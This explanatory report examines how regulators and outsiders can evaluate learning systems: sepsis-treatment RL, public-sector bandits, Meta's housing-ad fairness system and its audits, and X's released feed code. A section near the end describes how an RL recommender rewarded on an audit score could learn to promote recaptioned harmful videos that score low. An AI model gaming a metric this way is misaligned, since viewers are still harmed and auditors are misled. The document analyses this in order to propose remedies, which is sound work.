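When a company asks regulators to approve a system that has never made a decision, they have no record of its effects, just as a seller that has always charged one price has no record of what customers would have done at another. Change plans and Reward Reports both rest on the assumption that tests before launch predict what happens afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for a system that makes one decision per person when the result is soon known, but poor for a system that guides a patient's treatment over several days.

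### Judging a rule that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 800 patients and drug B to 200 similar patients, and 150 of those given drug B survived. A new rule would give everyone drug B. Of the 1,000 records, 200 fit that rule, so each represents five patients, and the estimated survival rate is 5 × 150/1,000 = 75%.

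The five is a weight: the probability that the new rule would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors would (1/0.2). When treatment involves a series of decisions, the evaluator multiplies the weights for all of them:

w = [n(a₁|s₁) / d(a₁|s₁)] × [n(a₂|s₂) / d(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here s₁ is the patient's state at the first step and a₁ is the treatment the patient received. The new rule would give that treatment with probability n, and the doctors gave it with probability d. If the new rule allows only one treatment in each state, n is 1 when a₁ is that treatment and 0 when it isn't. If the doctors' treatment differs from the rule's at even one step, the product is zero and the patient drops out of the estimate.

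When treatment involves many decisions, almost no patient records follow the new rule at every step. Suppose the rule matches the doctors' choices 70% of the time at each step, and the matches are independent. After five steps, about 17% of the records (0.7⁵) still follow the rule. After 20 steps, only 0.08% do, or about 1 in 1,250. A hospital with 10,000 records would have about eight useful ones. If six of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate would be 75%, and one more death would cut it to 62.5%.

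Real records can provide just as little evidence. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied rules for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received every treatment that the learned rule recommended. These patients spent an average of 3.7 four-hour periods in intensive care, compared with 13 for patients overall, because a shorter stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the rule. The estimate of the rule's performance therefore relied on a few unusual patients. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

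An evaluator can use more of the records by building a model of how patients respond to each treatment, then simulating the new rule. But the model can greatly overestimate how well the rule works. In the sepsis study, the reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 per time step. About 21% of patients died, so the value of the doctors' treatment, discounted over 13 steps, was roughly 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) = 30 points. With no deaths, it would have been about 51. The model estimated the learned rule's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

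The learned rule also depended on how the researchers summarised each patient. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, trained a rule, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new rules matched the first on only 26% of treatments. A regulator would therefore learn little about one of these rules from evidence for another.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

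Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see at the bedside that 500 of them are getting worse. The doctors give a drug to 400 of the worsening patients and 100 of the others. The drug has no effect, so half of the worsening patients and a tenth of the others die whether or not they receive it.

Among patients who got the drug, 200 + 10 = 210 out of 500 die, or 42%. Among those who didn't, 50 + 40 = 90 out of 500 die, or 18%. An evaluator who saw only the records would conclude that a useless drug more than doubles the risk of death, and would favour a rule that never gives it. The evaluator would make the same mistake with a million more records. No statistical test can confirm that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, so somebody who knows the disease has to make that judgement.

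The reward can introduce a similar error even when the records include how ill a patient was. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained RL systems to choose drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Each patient required only two decisions, but doctors used some treatments so rarely that the weighting method had an effective sample of about 94. Rhee therefore relied mainly on a method that uses a model to estimate the value of each treatment. By this method, RL appeared to do better than the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002 for the most favourable result.

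The reward came mostly from a disability score three months later, where 0 means no symptoms and 6 means death. That score depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Suppose one patient is expected to score 4 but scores 3, while another is expected to score 1 but scores 2. The raw score ranks the second patient's treatment higher, although only the first patient did better than expected.

When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the estimated benefit fell by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The correction may also remove some of a drug's real effect, but Rhee estimates this at no more than about 27%. The original result had received a very reassuring score on a standard check for unrecorded causes, because that check doesn't test for problems in the reward. The study covers one registry and doesn't establish whether some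 groups of patients would benefit.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment seems to suit RL. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. The best-known attempt to learn the answer is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It sorted patients into 750 states and recommended doses every four hours, with 90-day survival as the goal. On average, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given.

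Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system analysed the records of 96,000 American patients and matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. This result was inferred from the records, because no patient had been treated on the system's advice. The university also reported that mortality was lowest when doctors gave the doses the system recommended.

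That second finding is weaker than it sounds. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team, plotted deaths against the gap between the doses patients received and the doses a learned rule recommended. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but the plots had the same shape for a rule that picked doses at random and for one that never recommended treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any rule that usually recommends small doses will appear to save lives.

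Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician's evaluation in 2019, reporting that in most of their tests a rule of giving no drugs also scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug rule's score is calculated only from patients who received no drugs, who tend to be the healthiest. They added that their own system often recommends drugs, so the same bias can't explain its score. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

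The reply shows that the AI Clinician doesn't simply recommend doing nothing, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were typical. When Gottesman and colleagues tested a closely related system, the patients whose treatment matched its advice had unusually short stays.

As a safety measure, the team let the system recommend only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or less had. But 5% is still rare, and at that rate only 1 patient in 400 would have received the recommended treatment at two steps in a row.

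Komorowski and colleagues said their system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device and needed testing with patients. They have since taken it into working intensive care units for a "passive evaluation" (the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*). In a follow-up with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, doctors were to judge the system's advice in real time (Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*). That study was observational and due to finish in June 2023, but AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown. A study of this kind can show whether doctors find the advice sensible, but not whether it saves lives. There is no known randomised trial of the AI Clinician's effect on survival.

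### When to start vasopressin

The strongest recent study addresses a narrower question, the timing of a second drug for septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Patients usually receive norepinephrine first. Doctors can then add vasopressin, but no trial has established the best time to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained an RL system on data from 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the learned rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

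The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' actions matched the rule, patients' odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval, 9% to 27%).

The evidence for this system is better than the evidence for the AI Clinician. The system made one type of decision, and the researchers tested it at hospitals it had not learned from. Their regression compared care hour by hour, so one disagreement didn't remove a patient from the analysis. But an hour also counted as a match when the doctor didn't start the drug and the rule didn't recommend it. Among patients for whom the doctor started the drug and the rule recommended it, the two start times fell in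 the same hour only 14% of the time.

The result also depended on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.99, the system looked about 100 hours ahead. When the researchers lowered the factor to 0.95, which shortened this to about 20 hours, the apparent reduction in the odds of death shrank to 9% and could have been due to chance. It was also not statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally.

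Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Ignoring discounting, these two parts would still give 25 − 20 = 5 points for a patient whose dose fell in 25 separate hours and who then died. Murray and colleagues suggest testing a reward in which nothing can outweigh a death.

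They also point out that the records lacked important causes of survival, such as whether the patient got the right antibiotics and whether doctors removed the source of the infection. A hospital that gives antibiotics promptly, for example, might also start vasopressin early. They calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a much smaller reduction in deaths, about 5%, which may be due to chance. But those trials mostly tested whether to use such a drug, not when to start it, and better timing could plausibly help more.

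Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to introduce the system in real clinical settings. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate trial that is already testing when to start vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between telling doctors to start it when norepinephrine reached 0.1 and telling them to wait until it reached 0.4. Doctors could depart from either instruction. The researchers expected about 2,050 patients, enough to detect a fall in deaths within 28 days from 33% to 27.6%.

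ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, and there are no known results. If patients do better with the lower threshold, doctors will have good reason to start vasopressin earlier. They still won't know whether they need RL to decide when to start it, since a rule based on a single number in the patient's chart would have been enough to produce that benefit.

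Any system that only gives advice also needs to be tested with the people who receive it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often critical care doctors chose the treatment experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always accepting the AI's advice. Testing the software alone estimates only the second figure. A doctor might ignore good advice, or respond to it by choosing a nearby dose that nobody recommended.

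### Learning during a trial

Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, avoids many of these problems because it learned during a clinical trial. Anna Trella, Susan Murphy and colleagues ran the trial in 2023 and 2024. A contextual bandit decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each participant a prompt, and it updated its rule every week. Its reward was based on how well participants brushed, as measured by an electronic toothbrush, with a penalty for prompts likely to annoy them.

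The designers kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so every decision was partly random. This meant sending some prompts that were predicted to be useless. But it also kept the weight of any single decision to at most 1/0.2 = 5, so researchers can later use the records to estimate how a different rule would have performed. The system chose whether to send each prompt by drawing a random number against a recorded probability, so no doctor's unrecorded impression can bias the comparison.

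The team also monitored the algorithm itself. If a software fault stopped the toothbrush from sending data, and the system treated the missing data as a failure to brush, it would learn that prompts don't work. Staff received automatic alerts about problems like missing data, and the app had simple backup procedures for when the learning system failed.

### Border tests and phone calls

Public agencies have run some of the most informative field tests. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders but could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for COVID-19. Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with their country, region, age and sex. A contextual bandit grouped them into types, used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each type, and chose whom to test. Most tests went to types with high estimates, and some went to types with little data.

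The system ran at all 40 Greek points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who designed it, reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules that used only published statistics about each country's epidemic would have.

Both figures, like those in the sepsis studies, are estimates of what other rules would have achieved, but they are much more trustworthy. The system made only one decision per traveller, the result came back within days, and the researchers knew how the system had chosen whom to test. Evidence from August might still have been a poor guide to October, because infection rates were changing quickly. The system addressed this by continuing to test types of traveller on which it had little recent data.

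ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and staff have time to phone only a few. Aditya Mate and colleagues (2022) used a bandit algorithm that predicts how a call would change each woman's chance of listening in later weeks. They randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. One group received only the automated messages, one also received calls in a fixed rotation, and one also received calls chosen by the system. The system reduced the loss of listeners by about 30% compared with the other methods.

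The trial compared two randomly chosen groups, so nobody had to guess what would have happened without the system. It was also easy to justify, since a wrong decision meant only that one woman got an unnecessary call and another missed a useful one. The trial measured listening rather than health, but in *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Arpan Dasgupta and colleagues found that women whose calls were scheduled by AI were also more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth.

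### Why government is harder than advertising

An advertiser learns within seconds whether somebody has clicked. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) warn of the "advertisement fallacy", the belief that methods that work in advertising will also work in government.

Agencies usually have more than one goal. The US tax authority, which audits around 1% or fewer of individual returns each year, wants to recover unpaid tax but must also estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. A system rewarded only for recovered money would select people already suspected of underpaying, and the agency would learn little about everyone else from those audits. Henderson and colleagues suggest either penalising inaccurate estimates in the reward or maximising recovered money subject to a minimum level of accuracy.

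Results can also take years. Brazil's anti-corruption agency used to audit local governments chosen at random. Researchers later calculated that choosing them with a prediction model would have uncovered nearly twice as much corruption. That calculation is credible because the random audits included places nobody suspected. But the agency has to choose next year's audits before this year's are finished. Results for small governments probably arrive first, so a system that learned from early results would have more data on them than on large ones.

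The results may also depend on who collects them. Two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores. If the stricter one works in the north of a city, a learning system may send more inspectors there, even if the restaurants in the south are just as dirty. The law may require the agency to explain its choice, and an accurate prediction isn't always a good reason. In one case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them so quickly. A system that used this prediction to decide who needed urgent care would have put these patients in danger.

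People can also try to manipulate the system. Henderson and colleagues imagine a group of similar companies that pool their money to fight every audit. Because these audits rarely succeed, the system learns to stop auditing the companies.

### When inspections create their own evidence

Suppose 10% of the businesses in each of two districts have violations. By chance, the records start with six violations in the first district and four in the second. The agency does 100 inspections a day, all in the district with more recorded violations, and finds ten violations a day. After 30 days, the records show 306 violations in the first district and four in the second, even though both districts have the same violation rate.

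Using rates instead of counts helps, but not enough. Suppose the original figures came from 50 inspections in each district, giving rates of 12% and 8%. After 30 days, the first district has 306 violations from 3,050 inspections, or 10.0%. The second still has four from 50, or 8%. The first district no longer looks much worse, but it still gets every inspection, so the agency never discovers that its figure for the second is too low.

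Suppose the agency reserves 20 inspections a day for random checks, ten in each district, and sends the other 80 to the district with the higher rate. After 30 days, the first district has 276 violations from 2,750 inspections (10.0%), and the second has 34 from 350 (9.7%). The agency can see that the two rates are practically the same. If it had kept using counts, it would have compared 276 with 34 and learned nothing from the random checks.

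In practice, with 300 random inspections in each district, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three or four percentage points between the districts' rates. The agency should divide its inspections evenly until the gap is too large to attribute to chance. It should also rotate its inspectors, because a strict inspector in one district would distort the rates too.

Henderson and colleagues see the same risk in environmental inspections, where an agency might keep visiting one factory while a worse polluter goes unnoticed. An agency that relies on its staff's intuition can make the same mistake. If a formal system records how it chose each site, somebody can at least check for the problem.

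### Exploring on people who cannot refuse

Random checks are a form of exploration, like the exploratory prompts in the Oralytics dental trial. But people who joined that trial had agreed to take part and could leave. Gazi and colleagues point out that users who find a health app annoying may delete it, which limits how much the system can experiment on them. Taxpayers can't opt out of dealing with the tax authority, and travellers who have already landed in Greece can't easily avoid a test.

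The main argument against exploring on such people is that it uses them for somebody else's benefit. A café owner who loses a morning to a random inspection gains nothing from the agency's better statistics. Exploration can also do much more serious harm. If a system refused disability benefits to a few applicants just to see what happened, some of them might lose their homes.

But an agency that never explores also treats people unfairly. In the inspection example, businesses in the first district would face 100 inspections a day indefinitely because of two extra violations in the original records. Random selection gives everybody the same chance of being chosen, and it lets outsiders find out whether the rest of the system is biased. Brazil was already choosing its audits by lottery long before anyone proposed using RL.

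It seems reasonable to judge exploration by what the unlucky person loses. An unneeded phone call or COVID test is a small burden, so an agency could impose it under a published rule. In medicine, exploration should stay among treatments that informed doctors already consider acceptable, as both vasopressin thresholds were. With benefits, an agency can often explore in the applicant's favour. The US Social Security Administration uses software to identify disability claims that are likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. It could test the software by also quickly reviewing a random sample of the claims the software passed over. Nobody would be refused because of the experiment, though other applicants might wait slightly longer.

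The agency should also weigh the harm from exploring against what it might learn. Suppose targeted inspections find violations 15% of the time and random ones 5%. If the agency makes 20 of its 100 daily inspections random, it will miss an average of 2 more violations a day (20 × (0.15 − 0.05)). It could easily accept that for missing labels, but for contaminated baby food it would need a stronger reason to explore, such as a real chance that it is overlooking a new source of contamination.

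### Which systems can be tested in advance

Past records are most reliable for predicting a new rule's effects when there are few decisions per person, outcomes arrive quickly, and the earlier choices were partly random, with known probabilities. The new rule also has to resemble what people have already tried.

| System | How far past records can predict its effects | What still needs a test in use |
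|---|---|---|
| Border testing | Well, for a short time | Whether infection patterns have changed |
| Health prompts and support calls | Fairly well, if earlier choices were partly random | Whether people tire of them, and whether their health improves |
| Inspections and audits | Well, if some were random | Whether businesses adapt to the new rule |
| Sepsis treatment | Poorly | Whether patients live longer |
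| Ride dispatch and video feeds | Poorly | How drivers, creators and other users respond |

Better medical records would not solve the problem in the last row. A sepsis patient's treatment has little effect on the next patient, so a randomised trial can measure it. But drivers share the same pool of passengers, so Lyft had to test its dispatch method on whole regions at a time. Video makers respond to the feed that most people see, so even a careful trial before launch can miss their response (exo-feedback).

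For sepsis, a regulator could accept good results from past records as grounds for allowing a trial, but not for approving general use. Once a version had succeeded in a trial, a predetermined change plan could permit small changes to it, because the trial records would come from a system close to the changed version. For feeds and dispatch, the regulator could require a region-by-region launch, with measurements agreed beforehand and the old system ready to be restored. Henderson and colleagues recommend much the same for government, along with continuous oversight instead of a single check when an agency buys the software.

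## Can outsiders verify that a learning system meets a legal target?

Agreeing on measurements before a launch is useful only if someone outside the firm can check the results. The best-documented attempt at such a check concerns Meta, which used RL to meet numerical targets for housing ads on Facebook and Instagram under a court-approved settlement. An outside reviewer confirmed that Meta met the targets, but worked from totals that Meta supplied. Meta could also have met the targets without showing housing ads to any more people.

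### How Meta narrows the gap

Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software selects which of those people see it. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that this software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. The parties settled immediately. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system to reduce the disparities in who sees ads.

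The settlement counts impressions, meaning each time somebody sees an ad. Suppose women account for 50% of all the ads that an apartment ad's eligible audience saw in the past 30 days, but for 60% of the impressions of the apartment ad itself. The gap for sex is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1, or 10%

10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Meta calculates a gap for race the same way, using four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else. It doesn't record users' race, so it estimates it from surnames and postcodes.

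Ads compete for each space on a user's screen in an automatic auction. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta uses RL to raise or lower a housing ad's bid, which changes its chance of winning. The state combines a numerical summary of the user, which leaves out race and sex, with a record of which groups have seen too little of the ad so far. To protect privacy, the system receives its reward only after a batch of impressions, and Meta adds random noise. If women have seen too little of the ad, and the next ten impressions go to seven women and three men, the reward without noise is 7 − 3 = 4.

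Meta trained the system on simulated auctions and then froze its decision rule, so in use it just checks the gap and adjusts the bids. In simulation, the better of two versions cut the share of ads with a gap above 10% by 92% for sex and 68% for race. In a two-week live test, the reductions were 76% and 54%. The system worked, but a regulator who had relied on the simulation would have overestimated its effect.

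### The reviewer's results

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets, rising in stages, for the percentage of housing ads whose gaps had to stay within 10% and within 5%. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the department approved the choice. Meta pays Guidehouse for the reviews.

Guidehouse issued its first report in June 2023. The fifth, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

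| Gap | First report: target | First report: result | Fifth report: target | Fifth report: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from Meta's own totals for each ad. It could catch arithmetic errors but could not check the totals themselves, because it had no records of individual users. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data it created, and found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Meta requires a probability of 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable and consistent with other research.

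The reviewer's formal position was stronger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced that Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes over that information. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no filings after January 2023, so nobody seems to have asked the judge to order more disclosure.

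### An independent test

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), researchers tested Meta's system as ordinary advertisers by running 36 pairs of ads, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours. The ads in each pair were identical except that the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which switched on the system. Meta requires advertisers to label genuine housing ads, so the researchers used ads for things like hair products, golf and university courses, which could also run without the label.

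Eighteen of the pairs, half of the total, measured race. In all 18, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 the system brought it below 5%. The gap for sex was usually below 5% even without the system.

This is good evidence that the system changes who sees an ad, but weaker evidence that it meets the legal target. Meta doesn't publish the make-up of an ad's eligible audience as the settlement defines it, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that had the system switched on. If the system had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix of people, this test would not have revealed it.

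The researchers also measured reach and cost, which the settlement does not cover. Ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six pairs of hair-product ads, both groups they compared saw less of the ad.

That loss was avoidable. When the researchers spent $5 on each of four groups (Black men, Black women, White men and White women), they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did with the same $20. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

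Meta had voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, for which it had no legal targets. In a smaller test, the researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label. Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions when it was labelled as a housing ad, 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% when it had no label. The voluntary version lowered Black users' share much less than the housing version did, but a test of one type of ad isn't enough to prove that legal targets caused the difference.

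### What the targets left out

Compliance in the Meta case was unusually easy to check. The parties had agreed on one number, Meta could calculate it soon after an ad ran, and a judge could enforce it. Nobody had to understand how the RL system worked, because the targets applied to its results. The system's reward also closely matched those targets, so it could earn little extra reward by missing them.

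Still, the number is a poor measure of access to housing. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, gives the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is evenly split, the gap is zero, although 100 times as many men have seen the ad. The gap would also be zero if Meta cut an ad's impressions among men from 600 to 400 to match the 400 among women, although no woman would gain anything from the change.

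An ad with a gap of 10% can also exclude a small group completely. Suppose Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience, as the settlement measures it, and receive none of the impressions, while White users receive 10 percentage points more than their share. The gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, so the ad meets the looser limit. It would fail the 5% limit, but by the fifth report only 61% of the larger ads had to meet that limit.

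Measuring race and sex separately can also hide gaps between combinations of the two. If an audience were split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, Meta could show an ad only to the White women and Black men and still have no gap by race or sex. The targets also don't cover other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as disability and national origin.

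An ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with just over a thousand. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. A random 19% of the political ads would account for about 19% of impressions, but the largest 19% would account for 79%. There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest housing ads, but outsiders could not have detected this from the published percentages.

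### After the court's oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. No known public report says whether it was extended, whether Meta kept the system running, or whether housing ads still meet the targets. The Justice Department's case page lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. The page was last updated in January 2025, so later reports may exist.

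Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, part of its advertising rules, requires US housing advertisers to identify their ads, but this doesn't show how the software handles them. If the legal targets have lapsed, housing ads are now in the same position as job and credit ads. It would be worthwhile for outsiders to repeat the paired test, which they could do cheaply.

### What X's published code leaves out

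A company might publish its system's code to help outsiders check it. X released much of the code for its feed in 2023, saying this would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". It updated the code in 2025.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much X's released code reveals. Because the release has about 615,000 lines, they started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They ignored old code that the current feed no longer uses, which contained 36 references that could have been mistaken for missing pieces. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X didn't publish.

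They sorted the parts of the system by how much an outsider can learn about them:

| What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The method and its settings | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| The method, but not the settings in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Only a request to another service | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
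| Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content |

The parts that filter and rank posts fell into the last two categories. The 2025 update made this worse, because it gave Grok a role in moderation, labelling and ranking but did not include the model or its instructions.

Even one missing setting can change the feed. The published code multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, but X can use a different number in practice. Suppose a post from a followed account scores 0.65 and one from an unfollowed account scores 0.80. Multiplying by 0.75 lowers the second post's score to 0.60 and puts it below the first, while multiplying by 0.90 lowers it only to 0.72 and keeps it on top.

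Nobody could reproduce a real user's feed from this release. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code. The release is still useful because a regulator could use the list of 13 dead ends to identify the missing pieces and demand them from X.

Some questions would be hard to answer even with access to a complete system. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender in which nine components each suggested films and a later stage picked the top ten. For one user, the list left out *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one component did not bring the film onto the list, and neither did switching off three others together. With all four off, the film rose to sixth place, because the first component had been helping rival films.

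Across nearly 259,000 cases, tests that switched off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the instances in which a component was responsible for the result. The figure is low partly because responsibility was defined broadly, to include components that matter only after other changes. A regulator who only wants to know whether switching off one component would help can test that directly. But to find out why a system made a particular decision, an auditor needs to be able to run the system, including every later stage that would respond to a change.

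### Working without the firm's data

When firms withhold data, researchers can study only the questions that their workarounds allow. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so Imana and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's location indicated their race. They could therefore study only that state's voters and compare only Black and White users. They also could not see how Meta changed the bids, so they inferred the system's effect on costs from the final results. Ebadolahi concludes that outsiders cannot fully audit the system because Meta releases too little data.

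Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one of those audits had examined source code, and it studied news apps. Researchers therefore learn most of what they know about feeds by watching their output, which can show that a feed favours angry posts but not why. The DSA's data-access rules could change that, but in the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok and Meta don't give researchers adequate access even to public data.

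Firms have a good reason not to hand over everything. A file showing which housing ads each person saw and an estimate of that person's race would be dangerous if it leaked. But an auditor could analyse these records inside the company's secure systems and take away only the totals. That would protect users about as well as Guidehouse's arrangement did, and the auditor could check where the totals came from.

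### Improving the score without reducing the harm

Better data can't fix a bad measure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a platform could improve its audit score by recommending different versions of the same harmful material. Suppose software gives every video a harm score from 0 to 1, and the law caps the average score of the videos a feed recommends at 0.20. A video promoting self-harm scores 0.85, but the same video with a new caption scores only 0.10.

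If 40% of recommendations are for the original version and the rest are for harmless videos that score 0, the average is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, and the platform fails. If it switches to the new caption, the average falls to 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, and the platform passes even though viewers see as much harmful material as before. The platform could fill the whole feed with the recaptioned video and still pass with a score of 0.10.

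The paper's central result is that this weakness exists whenever two equally harmful versions of something get different scores. If engineers add the audit score to an RL system's reward, the system can learn to prefer the low-scoring versions without anyone at the platform planning the deception. The regulator could at least learn from a Reward Report that the score had become part of the reward.

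Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group versions that mean the same thing and give them all the highest score in the group. Both captions would then score 0.85, so the platform would gain nothing by changing the caption. If every group of harmful videos has a top score of at least 0.85, a feed that passes can contain at most 0.20/0.85 = 23.5% harmful videos. Burnat and Davidson prove that their correction is the smallest one that gives equivalent versions the same score and never lowers a score.

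The auditor would have to publish rules for deciding which versions belong together. For example, "I hate women" and "I despise women" express the same hostility to the same group, so they would share a score. If the auditor links versions in a chain, errors can build up, because each version may resemble the next while the first and last mean quite different things. Even a low average error rate offers little protection, since a platform can concentrate on the few items the auditor grouped wrongly.

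The remedy also depends on the software recognising at least one version of each harmful item. If the highest score in some harmful group were 0.10, the calculated limit would be 0.20/0.10 = 200%, which guarantees nothing. Burnat and Davidson tested their method only on artificial examples and assumed that the platform uses only versions covered by the published rules. They show how a platform could cheat but do not establish that any platform does.

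### What a regulator would need

A better target for housing ads would be based on how many different people in each group saw an ad, and Meta would not be allowed to close the gap between groups by reaching fewer people overall. Results would also be reported separately for small groups and for combinations such as Black women. Meta could still comply by showing ads to people with no interest in moving, so the regulator might also ask a sample of users which housing ads they wanted to see.

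The regulator should choose the data itself. It could draw a random sample from Meta's full list of ads, giving large ads a higher chance of selection, and check the totals for those ads against records of individual users. It could also buy test ads, as Imana and colleagues did, and compare the results with Meta's reports. The regulator should also choose the data for the proposed audits of pricing systems, because a seller could make its profits look more competitive by omitting some of its prices.

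Checks also have to follow major updates. Suppose 90% of ads meet a limit for three months, and then a faulty update cuts the figure to 60% in the fourth. The four-month average is 82.5%, which would pass an 81% target. Monthly figures would reveal the problem, and a quick test after each major update could catch it sooner. These checks are needed even if the RL system is frozen, because Meta can still change the rest of the auction.

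Before adopting a measure, a regulator could pay an independent team to find ways of passing it without reducing the harm. Such a team would probably have noticed that Meta could show an ad to one woman 100 times. The regulator could then publish the improved measure so that firms know what to aim for, but keep some test ads or accounts secret so that firms can't prepare for them.

Verifying compliance would be harder for a video feed, where the harm is more difficult to count. In August 2026 Meta settled a case with American states over harm to minors. The agreement includes five years of independent audits, according to the privacy group EPIC. An auditor can easily check whether Meta hides like counts by default and offers teenagers a chronological feed, as it promised, but finding out whether those changes make teenagers healthier would take an experiment.
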